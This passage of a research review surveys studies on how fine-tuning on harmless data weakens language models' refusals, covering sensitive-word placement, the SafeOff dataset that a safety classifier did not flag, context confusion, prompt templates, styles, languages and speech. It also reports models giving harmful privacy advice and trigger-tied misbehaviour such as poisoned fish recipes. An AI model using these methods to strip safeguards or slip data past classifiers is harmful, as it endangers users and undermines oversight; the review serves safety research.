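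| Placement | One word: refused before | Harmful compliance after | Two words: refused before | Harmful compliance after | Four words: refused before | Harmful compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 13% | 81% | 9% | 100% | 17% |
| End | 72% | 9% | 64% | 6% | 94% | 5% |
| Scattered | 33% | 11% | 43% | 32% | 91% | 69% |

Before training, the model refused 94% of prompts with four words at the end and 91% of prompts with four words scattered throughout. After training, it complied with 5% of harmful requests when the words were at the end and 69% when they were scattered. Across all nine conditions, the initial refusal rate hardly predicted later compliance (rank correlation 0.10).

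Wang and colleagues conclude that transfer requires both a large transition from refusing to answering and the absence of a shortcut. A single sensitive word whose position varied caused few refusals, so the transition was small and there was little transfer. Words in a fixed position caused many refusals but still little transfer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to ignore sensitive words in a predictable position, without changing its other refusals.

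An extension of the earlier toy model shows how that could work. Let $s$ be 1 for any prompt with sensitive wording, and let $m$ be a marker that is above zero only when the wording stands in the fixed place. The model refuses with probability

$$r = \sigma(-1 + w_s s + w_m m).$$

Suppose that $w_s = 4$ and $w_m = 0$ at the start, so the model refuses 95% of prompts with sensitive wording, harmful or not. It then trains on the altered harmless prompts until it refuses only 5% of them. For this, the sum inside the function has to fall from 3 to $-3$, and gradient descent lowers each weight in proportion to its input:

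| Marker in the training prompts | $w_s$ after training | Refusal of harmful requests without the marker |
|---|---|---|
| None ($m=0$) | $-2.0$ | 5% |
| Weak ($m=1$) | 1.0 | 50% |
| Strong ($m=3$) | 3.4 | 92% |

The model fits its training prompts equally well in all three cases. When the marker is strong, it does so mostly by lowering $w_m$, which doesn't change how it responds to ordinary harmful requests.

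It is less obvious why scattered words would offer no shortcut, since the model could learn to disregard them wherever they occur. Wang and colleagues tried to measure shortcuts before training by testing how easily a linear classifier could tell altered prompts from the originals using the model's activations. Eight examples were enough in every experimental condition, including scattered words, so the measure couldn't explain the difference. For now, researchers can infer that a dataset offers a shortcut only after seeing that training on it did little damage, which makes the second condition hard to refute.

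The grid also has only one run per cell, and the case for two conditions depends mostly on the two cells with high compliance. Given how much rates can vary between random seeds, the 32% could partly be chance, but the gap between 5% and 69% is probably too wide for that. Runs on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave similar results. Words at the start caused little harmful compliance, words at the end caused an early rise that mostly faded, and scattered words caused the highest compliance through step 300.

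### Larger transitions do more damage

Wang and colleagues then varied the size of the transition without using fixed words. They took 100 Alpaca examples and made four versions of each prompt, which the model was increasingly inclined to refuse. The answers stayed the same. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on each set for 250 steps, and a judge graded its replies to AdvBench on Qi and colleagues' scale from 1 to 5:

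| Set | Refusal loss per token | Prompts refused before training | Average harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 6% | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 18% | 1.62 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 49% | 1.72 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the original prompts gave a harmfulness score of 1.00, about the same as before fine-tuning (1.01). Harmfulness therefore rose with every increase in initial refusal, but more than half of the total rise came between the first two sets, where initial refusals rose only from 6% to 18%. Each set had only one run, so little can be concluded from the exact shape of the curve.

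### Comparison with other training data

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues built a dataset called SafeOff, again from Alpaca prompts changed to make refusal more likely, with the original answers. A safety classifier flagged none of its examples as harmful. They compared it with unaltered Alpaca examples, with the Alpaca subset that He and colleagues had selected for its similarity to harmful data, and with an openly harmful dataset. These are the average harmfulness scores after 300 steps:

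| Model | Test set | Ordinary Alpaca | He and colleagues' subset | SafeOff | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | AdvBench | 1.04 | 1.20 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 1.68 | 1.57 | 2.53 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 1.50 | 1.60 | 2.72 | 3.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 1.13 | 1.59 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 1.69 | 2.24 | 2.78 | 3.46 |
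| Llama-3.1-8B | SORRY-Bench | 1.36 | 1.88 | 2.74 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | AdvBench | 1.00 | 1.04 | 2.08 | 4.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | HarmBench | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.92 | 3.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | SORRY-Bench | 1.08 | 1.19 | 2.02 | 3.63 |

SafeOff did more damage than either of the other harmless datasets in all nine rows, and less than the openly harmful data. Changing the prompts did not do as much damage by itself. On Llama-3.2-3B, plain paraphrases of the Alpaca prompts gave an AdvBench score of 1.27 after 1,000 steps, compared with 2.47 for SafeOff.

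Llama-3.1-8B refused only 34% of the SafeOff prompts before training, but this rate understates how much the prompts raised the probability of refusal. Even on the prompts that the model did not refuse, the fixed refusal sentence was about ten million times as probable, on geometric average, as on the original prompts, with a probability of roughly 1 in 4,300. This increase was expected, because Wang and colleagues designed the prompts to produce it.

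A firm's own data would rarely consist entirely of such prompts, so it matters how much ordinary data dilute the effect. Wang and colleagues varied the share of SafeOff in a set of 1,000 examples and filled the rest with ordinary Alpaca. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for 1,000 steps and tested it on AdvBench:

| Share of SafeOff | Harmful compliance | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.33 |
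| 30% | 15% | 1.42 |
| 50% | 15% | 1.40 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.48 |
| 90% | 72% | 2.27 |
| 100% | 94% | 2.47 |

Most of the damage appeared only when SafeOff made up more than 70% of the data. A few previously refused prompts in an otherwise ordinary dataset should therefore do much less damage than the main results suggest.

Other kinds of harmless data gave less protection. Training on 1,000 SafeOff examples and 2,000 SAMSum chat summaries led to 96% harmful compliance and an average harmfulness of 1.90, even though SafeOff was only a third of the data. The number of SafeOff examples may matter more than their share, or ordinary instructions may protect refusals better than summaries do. The results are also noisy. When GSM8K math problems replaced the summaries, harmful compliance was 95% with 1,500 problems and 56% with 2,000.

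### How harmful were the answers?

Wang and colleagues measured 94% compliance by phrase matching, but the average score was only 2.47 out of 5, which limits how many of the replies can have been seriously harmful. A score of 5 is 4 points above the minimum of 1, so at most $(2.47-1)/4$, or 37%, of the replies can have scored 5. The true share must be lower, because the judge gave many replies scores from 2 to 4.

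Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, also found a gap between compliance and harmfulness. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on Alpaca and graded the replies to 1,840 unsafe prompts with two classifiers, one for compliance and one for harm. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, so the models often gave safe answers without refusing. In the smallest model, harmfulness often fell during training while compliance rose.

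A judge can also overstate harm. After training on multiple-choice questions, one of the models answered unsafe prompts with single letters, and the harm classifier labelled many of these replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that harmfulness usually rose in the first one or two passes over the data and then fell, so the measured harmfulness depends on when researchers stop training.

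The grid of fixed and scattered words is the experiment most exposed to these problems, because Wang and colleagues report only phrase-matching results for it. The 69% figure indicates that the model had largely stopped refusing, but it doesn't measure how many of the answers would have helped someone do harm.

### Is the unlearned refusal the cause?

Harmless prompts that a model refuses tend to resemble harmful ones. When Wang and colleagues made prompts more likely to be refused, they may also have made them more similar to harmful requests, in which case the similarity hypothesis would predict the same damage. In Ren and Sutherland's terms, both the error term and the kernel could have grown. The four matched sets don't separate these two effects, because only the answers were the same across sets.

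The grid offers some evidence that resemblance to harmful requests isn't the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues note that a sensitive word at the start makes a prompt read like a harmful request, while the same word in mid-sentence reads like noise. If resemblance were the whole explanation, words at the start should have done the most damage, but scattered words did.

Training can apparently make a model more compliant even when the data contains no prompts it used to refuse, so unlearning refusals can't be the whole explanation either. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 2% of He and colleagues' subset before training, but training on that subset still raised its HarmBench score to 2.24, compared with 1.69 for ordinary Alpaca. In the DataShield experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the most damaging Dolly examples were also mostly prompts that a model would normally answer.

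To test whether the transition causes the loss of refusals on harmful prompts, Wang and colleagues kept the SafeOff prompts but replaced the answers with refusals. Harmful compliance fell to 0%, as expected if the transition is the cause, but the result was inconclusive because the model had also learned to refuse most ordinary instructions. When every training answer was the same refusal, the model refused all 200 ordinary instructions in a separate test. When the training answers used 154 different refusals, it refused 66.5% of those instructions. The model trained on SafeOff with the original answers refused 3.5%, close to the 3.0% before training, so its loss of refusals on harmful prompts was not part of a general breakdown.

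After 25 training steps, the weight updates from SafeOff and from openly harmful data had a cosine of 0.14 in one type of weight matrix. This was barely more than the 0.11 between the updates from harmful data and from the SafeOff examples with their original prompts. Among the 5% of weights where the SafeOff and original-prompt updates differed most, the cosines were 0.13 and 0.04. With a second harmful dataset, they were 0.23 and 0.20. This is at best weak evidence that SafeOff and harmful data teach the model the same thing.

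*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) is about a defence against harmful fine-tuning, but it also tests an unprotected model for comparison. After training on helpful answers to 2,000 OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones, that model refused 14% of the safe XSTest questions, down from 24%, and 90% of the unsafe ones, down from 100%. Both rates fell by 10 points, as the transition account would predict, though the damage was far milder than with SafeOff. The experiment had no run on ordinary data, so some of the drop may be an effect of fine-tuning in general.

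In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found no loss of safety after training five base models on about 12,000 general examples and 1,300 harmless prompts of a kind that chat models often refuse. For Llama-3-8B, useful replies to OR-Bench's hard subset rose from 45% to 65%, while safe replies to AdvBench stayed at 100%. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because base models have few refusals to unlearn. The training answers also differed in that they addressed the safe reading of each prompt and pointed out what would be unsafe, so the model did not learn simply to answer.

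### Behaviour tied to fixed patterns

Research on inoculation prompting supports the idea that a fixed pattern can confine what a model learns. In this technique, as Anthropic describes it, developers change the training prompts to explicitly request an unwanted behaviour found in the data, then leave the request out when they use the model. In an example from *Inoculation Prompting*, every training answer is in Spanish and in capitals. If the training prompts tell the model to speak Spanish, it later answers in English but still uses capitals.

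The usual explanation is that the instruction accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn it as a general habit. Riché and Warncke (2026), in the LessWrong post *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, suspected that part of the effect does not depend on the instruction's meaning. Any fixed text in the training prompts might tie the learned behaviour to that text. They call this conditionalization, and count a behaviour as conditionalized if it is much stronger when the prompt contains the fixed text than with varied prompts that lack it.

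They repeated seven experiments from two earlier papers and added runs with irrelevant fixed prompts, such as a statement about the rotation of Venus. They also reworded the inoculation prompts, often in thousands of ways, so that no fixed text remained. Riché and Warncke rated the strength of the evidence themselves:

| What the training data taught | Irrelevant fixed prompts weakened the behaviour elsewhere | Rewording restored it |
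|---|---|---|
| Pairs of traits, such as French and playfulness | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No, it became stronger | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong |
| Exploiting the grading rule | Moderate | Strong |
| Code that passes given tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive forum replies | Moderate | Inconclusive |

An irrelevant sentence gives no reason for the unwanted behaviour, so its effect in five of the seven experiments suggests conditionalization. Rewording often brought back the unwanted behaviour along with the wanted one. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization explains part of the benefit of inoculation prompting, but they couldn't determine how much. They used small models and one random seed per result, and they didn't measure refusals.

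Keeping sensitive words in a fixed place is much like using a fixed prompt in Wang and colleagues' grid, and scattering them is much like rewording the prompt. In both cases, the behaviour spreads further when the training data have no constant feature for the model to associate with it.

However, varied wording doesn't always prevent conditional learning. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, with the reason worded differently each time. The model gave almost no harmful or hostile answers to standard questions, but when the questions came with a similar teaching purpose, 7.1% of its answers were harmful or hostile, averaged over seven seeds. GPT-4o showed little of this effect (0.3%).

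The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which contained poison. The poisoned recipes were all for fish dishes. The model never gave such answers to ordinary questions, but it did 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), bad behaviour tied to a special token often reappeared even when the prompt negated the instruction containing that token, although the strength of the effect varied widely between seeds.

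A shortcut may therefore hide a loss of refusals instead of preventing it. Wang and colleagues tested their models on ordinary AdvBench requests, which lack the added words in the fixed place. The model that complied with only 5% of these requests might comply with many more if they followed the pattern of its training prompts.

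## Overlap of situation, format and language

A learned behaviour could become tied to many features of a prompt besides its topic, such as the kind of decision it asks for, its style, its language and its template. Several experiments test which of these features lead a learned behaviour to transfer from one prompt to another.

### The same decision in a different situation

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) describe context confusion, in which a model learns a behaviour where it is appropriate and repeats it where it isn't. They found that training a model on good advice, such as telling a biologist to keep the raw data so colleagues can check the results, makes it more likely to give bad advice, such as telling a company to keep raw recordings of its customers at home. A filter that checks training examples one by one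 would not flag these, because the advice in each example is appropriate.

Bakman and colleagues tested three pairs of domains:

| Topic | Training examples | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Choosing animals by sex in farming and breeding | Equal treatment of men and women |
| Privacy | Keeping or sharing research data and open-source code | Handling users' private data |
| Physical safety | Factual descriptions of danger, such as animals jumping from cliffs | Advice on people's physical safety |

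For each pair, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions. It wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions in wording. Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on the training examples and had a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, score the answers from 0 to 100. They counted a score of 70 or more as misaligned. The share of misaligned answers rose in all twelve cases:

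| Model | Gender | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% → 34.4% | 1.0% → 11.9% | 6.9% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% → 29.2% | 0.2% → 15.3% | 6.3% → 17.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% → 43.6% | 2.4% → 31.2% | 25.8% → 31.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% → 51.1% | 2.2% → 28.2% | 20.9% → 27.2% |

One training question is whether a wildlife survey should filter out or keep background signals, and the answer recommends keeping the full recording. The matching test question is whether a smart-home service should get consent before keeping background signals. Llama-3-8B originally recommended getting consent. After fine-tuning, it recommended keeping the raw recordings with timestamps, and one reason it gave was that the noise can reveal when people are at home.

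This experiment measures bad advice rather than refusal. An aligned model should answer these questions, so the results don't show that the fine-tuned models would comply with more harmful requests. The paper's general tests don't settle that either, since they consist of eight open questions from research on broad misalignment, the safe XSTest questions, and harmless prompts from another safety dataset.

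The misalignment stayed mostly within the matching domain. On the three general tests, no model gave more than 6.2% misaligned answers. The largest spread to another domain was in Llama-3.2-3B, where training on descriptions of danger raised the rate of misaligned answers about privacy from 2.4% to 13.0%.

The small rises for the Llama models on physical safety probably understate the effect. Training Llama-3-8B on the other two topics roughly halved its misaligned answers about physical safety, from 20.9% to 11.7% and 10.4%. Fine-tuning on short, factual answers may have made the model more careful in general. The model trained on descriptions of danger gave more than twice as many misaligned answers as either of those two models.

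### Shared words or a shared kind of question

The test questions used much of the training questions' vocabulary, so shared words could have caused the effect. Bakman and colleagues had a model paraphrase the test questions with as few of the original words as possible. In a second version, the paraphrases also had to avoid the 20 words or word parts that most increased the probability of the learned answers.

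On privacy, both paraphrased versions lowered the rate of misaligned answers, especially for the Llama models, but it stayed well above the rate before fine-tuning. Paraphrases that kept the 20 influential words generally brought the rate closer to that for the original questions. On gender, paraphrasing helped the Qwen models most, and on physical safety it made little consistent difference. Words therefore contribute to context confusion but don't fully explain it. The paraphrases kept each question's goal and constraints, so the model still had to make the same kind of decision.

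General safety data did little to prevent the effect. Adding up to 4,000 safe answers to the 1,000 training examples left the rate of misaligned answers about privacy high, and the rate didn't fall steadily as more were added. Adding 50 good answers from the privacy domain returned the rate to its level before fine-tuning. For gender, 25 answers from that domain were enough. For physical safety, 10 were enough for the Llama models, while the Qwen models needed 50. These domain-specific examples came from the same generated set as the test questions, so examples from other sources might work less well. A developer would also have to know in advance which domain needed them.

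Good examples in the prompt also helped, without further training. Adding 2 to 32 of them almost eliminated the misaligned answers, except for Llama-3-8B on gender. A general reminder that appropriate behaviour depends on context was less reliable. It lowered the rate of misaligned answers by up to 6 points on privacy but sometimes raised it on the other topics.

### How the behaviour could cross over

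Bakman and colleagues attribute context confusion to similar representations. If two prompts have similar representations, training on one shifts both in similar ways. This explanation applies the reasoning behind the kernel in Ren and Sutherland's theory to layers inside the model.

Bakman and colleagues compared representations at the last token of each question. Before fine-tuning, the training and test questions were almost as similar to each other as the training questions were to one another. They were much less similar to questions from Dolly and XSTest. Fine-tuning shifted the representations of the training and test questions in similar directions.

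The next step was to find out whether this shift could cause the bad advice. For each layer $l$, Bakman and colleagues calculated the average change over the training questions,

$$s^l = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat h^l_{\text{last}} - h^l_{\text{last}}\big],$$

where $h^l_{\text{last}}$ is the last token's representation before fine-tuning and $\hat h^l_{\text{last}}$ the one after it. They then added a multiple of $s^l$ to the original model's representations of the test questions. The original model gave more misaligned answers than it did when they added a random vector, although its weights had not changed.

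They also tried to block the transfer. During fine-tuning, they subtracted a multiple of the test questions' average representation from the representations of the training questions. Misalignment fell substantially in most cases. The models still learned the training answers, but less well. Their average loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 in ordinary fine-tuning. Weaker learning could explain part of the drop in misalignment. The subtraction may also have acted as a shortcut, because it was applied throughout training but not during the test. Subtracting an unrelated vector of the same length would help separate these explanations from the one Bakman and colleagues prefer.

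The directions associated with misaligned answers were almost perpendicular across topics. The models therefore seem to have learned three separate habits rather than a general disposition to give bad advice.

### Context confusion in existing data

Synthetic questions written in pairs are close to a worst case, so Bakman and colleagues also looked for the effect in Dolly. They selected 391 examples in which the answer compares options and picks one. One asks which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. The matching test question asks which job applicants to avoid if you don't want an unreliable employee, and lists groups such as older, disabled and immigrant applicants.

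Training on the selected examples increased unfair answers more than training on 391 random Dolly examples. A second control used ten random sets of 391 examples, each with its own matching test questions. Misalignment again rose much less than with the selected examples, so resemblance between training and test questions isn't enough to explain the larger increase. The training examples must also teach a behaviour that would be wrong in the test questions, such as always choosing one of the options.

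Context confusion may also explain some privacy failures. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, fine-tuned six models on harmless data, including emotional conversations and debugging code that prints internal variables. The models began to share personal information inappropriately with software tools and across conversations, but still scored well on standard safety tests. Bakman and colleagues speculate that the models failed to distinguish contexts where sharing is appropriate from those where it isn't. Printing a variable while debugging fits this idea, but neither paper tests it directly.

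### Prompt templates

The template around a user's message is easier to isolate, because a researcher can change it without changing the message. In an early example, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, each copy with one of five templates, and tested each one with all five.

Three of the templates use Llama 2's standard chat markers. The first adds nothing else, the second adds the introductory wording used in Alpaca, and the third adds a safety prompt, an instruction to be helpful while staying safe. These are the rates of harmful compliance on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 requests that Lyu and colleagues wrote for the study, averaged over three seeds:

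| Template in training | Tested with plain template | Tested with Alpaca wording | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Plain | 11.0% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Alpaca wording | 8.1% | 46.4% | 1.0% |
| Safety prompt | 6.8% | 18.9% | 18.1% |

Some templates are safer than others even before fine-tuning, so the fair comparison is within each column. In all three columns, the model trained with the template used in the test complied with harmful requests most often. The model trained with the safety prompt complied with 18.1% of harmful requests when the prompt was present and 6.8% when it was absent. In its fine-tuning data, the safety prompt was followed only by direct answers to mathematics problems, so the model may have learned to answer directly whenever the prompt appeared.

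Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at deployment. A model fine-tuned this way with the plain template complied with 1.1% of harmful requests. It solved 30.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 33.5% for the model that had the safety prompt during both fine-tuning and deployment.

Training and testing with the same template didn't always produce the highest compliance. When tested with the plain template, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 22.8% of requests after training with that template and 36.3% after training with the safety prompt. Lyu and colleagues ran the same three-by-three comparison on two further datasets with Llama 2. Across all four experiments, each with three test templates, the matching training template gave the highest compliance in 9 of 12 cases, compared with about 4 expected by chance. The 9 included all four cases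 tested with the safety prompt.

The effect also spread between templates with related meanings. After Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 2 with a differently worded safety reminder, it complied with 10.1% of requests under the original safety prompt, compared with 1.1% after training with the plain template. Part of the damage seems to depend on the template's meaning, not only its exact wording.

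The format can also be part of the request itself. Lyu and colleagues made 100 requests that begin like a GSM8K problem and end by asking for help with something dangerous. When they added 2,483 safety examples to the mathematics data and used the plain template throughout, the model complied with 0.3% of DirectHarm4 requests but 14% of the disguised requests, up from 4% before fine-tuning. The safety examples were mostly short, direct requests, so they protected the model much better against requests in that form. This comparison is from a single run, and all 100 disguised requests are variations on one harmful request.

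### The style a user asks for

A style is part of what the user wants, unlike a template, which surrounds every message. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four versions of 1,000 Alpaca tasks. Two versions asked for a style, such as a list or a poem, either at the beginning or at the end of the prompt. The other two kept the original wording or removed the style. They then rewrote 2,134 harmful requests in the same ways and measured compliance over three runs.

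Models complied with harmful requests more often after every kind of training, and the increase was largest when the request asked for the style used in training. Whether the style request came first or last made little difference. Replacing half of the styled examples with versions that had no style request reduced the effect. Training on lists also caused the largest increase in compliance with harmful requests that asked for other styles, which fits the earlier findings about list-format data.

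In a larger experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples in one of six styles. The table shows how many percentage points harmful compliance rose on requests in the same style:

| Style | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 26.9 | 28.0 | 7.5 |
| Poem | 29.1 | 39.4 | 28.2 |
| News story | 39.7 | 34.2 | 1.6 |
| Legal document | 70.5 | 56.7 | 43.7 |
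| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | 13.2 | 16.0 |
| Code | 11.4 | 36.0 | 2.9 |

Only some of these rises depend on matching styles. After training on news stories, Llama's compliance rose by 34.2 points on news-style harmful requests but only 0.8 points on harmful requests in their original wording, so shared style had a strong effect. After training on legal documents, compliance rose by 56.7 points on legal-style requests and 52.3 points on the original wording, so most of that increase occurred whether or not the styles matched.

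In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the style a prompt asked for also mattered more than the wording of the request. Training on list requests made the model more likely to comply with harmful list requests, even when these were worded differently. The effect was much smaller when the training prompts and harmful prompts shared the opening word "create" but not the style.

However, the training answers changed along with the prompts. A model trained on requests for poems also learned to write poems, which rarely begin with an apology. When a harmful request asks for a poem, the model may comply because the request resembles its training prompts or because it has learned a form of answer that doesn't include refusals. Training on poem-like answers to prompts that don't ask for poems would help distinguish these explanations.

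### Does the training language suffer most?

If overlap in language caused the loss of refusals, a model fine-tuned in Portuguese should lose more of its refusals in Portuguese than in English. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) provide the largest set of relevant results in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They used Google's Gemini model to write 1,000 harmless examples in English, translated them into eight languages, and fine-tuned six models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Including repeats and variations, they evaluated 357 models.

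Each model answered the 440 harmful requests of SORRY-Bench in English and in the language of its training. Native speakers had checked the translated requests. These are the compliance rates for the smallest model in each family, averaged over three seeds:

| Model | Training language | English requests | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | (the same) |
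| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | (the same) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | (the same) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
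| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Safety did not always decline most in the training language. Training in Hindi raised Gemma's and Llama's compliance with harmful English requests more than training in English did, yet it made Llama less compliant with harmful requests in Hindi. Qwen complied with fewer harmful requests in every case, but it also complied with fewer harmless ones, so it had probably become less capable rather than safer.

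The larger models followed different patterns. After training in a language other than English, Gemma-3-4B generally complied with fewer requests in English but more in the training language. After training in Portuguese, its compliance in Portuguese quadrupled.

Hawkins and colleagues report that in two-thirds of cases, compliance in the training language rose by a larger ratio than compliance in English did after training in English. The same percentage-point rise produces a larger ratio in languages with lower starting rates. For Gemma-3-1B trained in Portuguese, compliance grew 3.4-fold in Portuguese and 2.4-fold in English, but the rise was about 42 percentage points in both languages.

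Another limitation is that they tested each model only in English and its training language, so the results can't show whether a third language would have been affected just as much. Nikkumbh and colleagues trained a model on English, Korean and Chinese, then tested it in those and other languages. The share of flagged replies rose by 12.7 points in Korean, 4.4 in Chinese and 0.9 in English. It also rose in languages absent from training, by 11.7 points in Thai, 9.4 in Javanese and 8.1 in Vietnamese.

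The flagged rate in Korean stayed at about 18% when Nikkumbh and colleagues replaced all the Korean examples with more English and Chinese ones. Training on English, Korean or Chinese alone raised that rate by 7 to 12 points. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 9.3 points in Swahili, another language left out of training, compared with 5.3 points in English.

The classifier in that study exaggerated the rise in Korean, and nobody has checked its labels in Thai, Javanese or Vietnamese. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that damage depends mainly on the training language, because the test language mattered more. Some languages may be vulnerable because the model's refusals were already weaker in them, but Nikkumbh and colleagues couldn't separate this from changes in answer style or classifier errors.

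Safety training seems to carry over less completely. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), a safety method worked consistently worse when it used only high-resource languages, those with plenty of available text, than when it also included other languages. After training on high-resource languages alone, Qwen3-8B still complied with 23.4% of MultiJail requests.

### Meaning and sound in spoken prompts

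Speech adds a kind of overlap that text doesn't have, because two recordings can sound alike even when their words are unrelated. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) tried to separate similarity in sound from similarity in meaning. They studied Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, three models that accept speech. In each, an encoder turns the sound into vectors for a language model, and fine-tuning changed only the language model.

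The training data came from 6,083 factual questions recorded by speakers with various English accents. Roh and colleagues ranked the questions in three ways by how close they were to spoken harmful requests. The first method compared the meaning of transcripts. The second compared sound, using a speech model that mainly represents voice, rhythm and recording conditions. The third used the encoder of Whisper, a speech recognition model whose vectors reflect both words and sound.

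They fine-tuned each model on the closest quarter of the questions, the farthest quarter or a random quarter, then played it the AdvBench requests in a synthetic voice. These are the harmful compliance rates:

| Training questions | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.6% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| Random | 5.4% | 13.9% | 5.2% |
| Closest in meaning | 87.1% | 20.2% | 9.4% |
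| Farthest in meaning | 3.3% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| Closest in sound | 34.6% | 2.9% | 23.5% |
| Farthest in sound | 2.1% | 6.0% | 10.8% |
| Closest by Whisper | 33.1% | 21.4% | 30.1% |

Questions close in meaning to harmful ones weakened refusals more than distant ones did in all three models, though only slightly more in Qwen2.5-Omni. Closeness in sound mattered for Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni but not for Audio Flamingo 3. Roh and colleagues attribute the differences to how each model processes the encoder's output. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni passes it on almost unchanged, while Audio Flamingo 3 compresses it and may discard details of the voice.

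That explanation is tentative because it rests on only three models, and the results are unstable. When Roh and colleagues trained Kimi-Audio on the quarter of the questions closest in sound, compliance was 34.6%. It was 1.5% with the closest half and 19.2% with the closest three-quarters. Training on the questions closest in meaning gave Kimi-Audio a compliance rate of 87.1% on AdvBench but 26.3% on a second set of harmful requests.

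The measure of sound is also limited because all the harmful requests used the same synthetic voice. The questions "closest in sound" may simply be those that most resemble that voice. Whisper's rankings had little to do with subject matter. For example, they placed a question about the date of the polio vaccine next to a request for hacking instructions.

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of sound better. Roh and colleagues kept the questions closest in meaning to the harmful requests and added background noise to the recordings. Kimi-Audio's compliance fell from 87.1% to 18.5% with traffic noise and to 1.0% with café noise, although the words were the same. The noise may have made the recordings less like the harmful requests, but it may also have made the questions harder to learn from.

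They also trained two models on transcripts of the questions closest in meaning. Audio Flamingo 3 then complied with only 2.1% of spoken harmful requests, compared with 20.2% after training on the recordings, which suggests that this model's loss of refusals depended on speech in the training data. Qwen2.5-Omni's compliance rose more after training on the transcripts (to 16.4%) than on the recordings (to 9.4%). Harmless training can therefore weaken a model's refusals of spoken requests even when the training data contains no speech.

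### Which features have been separated

The experiments differ in how well they isolate the feature they are about:

| Shared feature | What the researchers varied | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of decision | Wording of the test questions, and which Dolly examples to use | Subject and form of question, which changed together |
| Template | The text around identical problems | Instructions contained in the template |
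| Style | The style requested for identical tasks | The form of the answers |
| Language | The language of translated examples | Translation quality and the model's skill in each language |
| Meaning of speech | Which recorded questions to use | Other differences between the selected questions |
| Sound of speech | Which recordings to use, and background noise | The single synthetic voice, and difficulty of learning |

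The evidence is strongest for templates, because Lyu and colleagues kept both the training problems and the harmful requests fixed. It is next strongest for style, because the tasks stayed the same and changing the wording didn't remove the effect. For language, the better-controlled comparison suggests that overlap is not the main cause.

The subject of a prompt is harder to isolate, because changing the subject usually changes the answer too. Roh and colleagues came closest to isolating it by selecting training questions by meaning. The questions were all recorded factual ones, so the form of the task varied little, and the researchers measured compliance with harmful requests directly. But selecting this way also gathers questions that resemble each other, and Hsiung and colleagues consider that similarity a separate cause of damage. A cleaner test would compare equally uniform sets of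 questions, some on subjects close to those of the harmful requests and others on distant subjects.

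## What changes inside the model when refusals weaken

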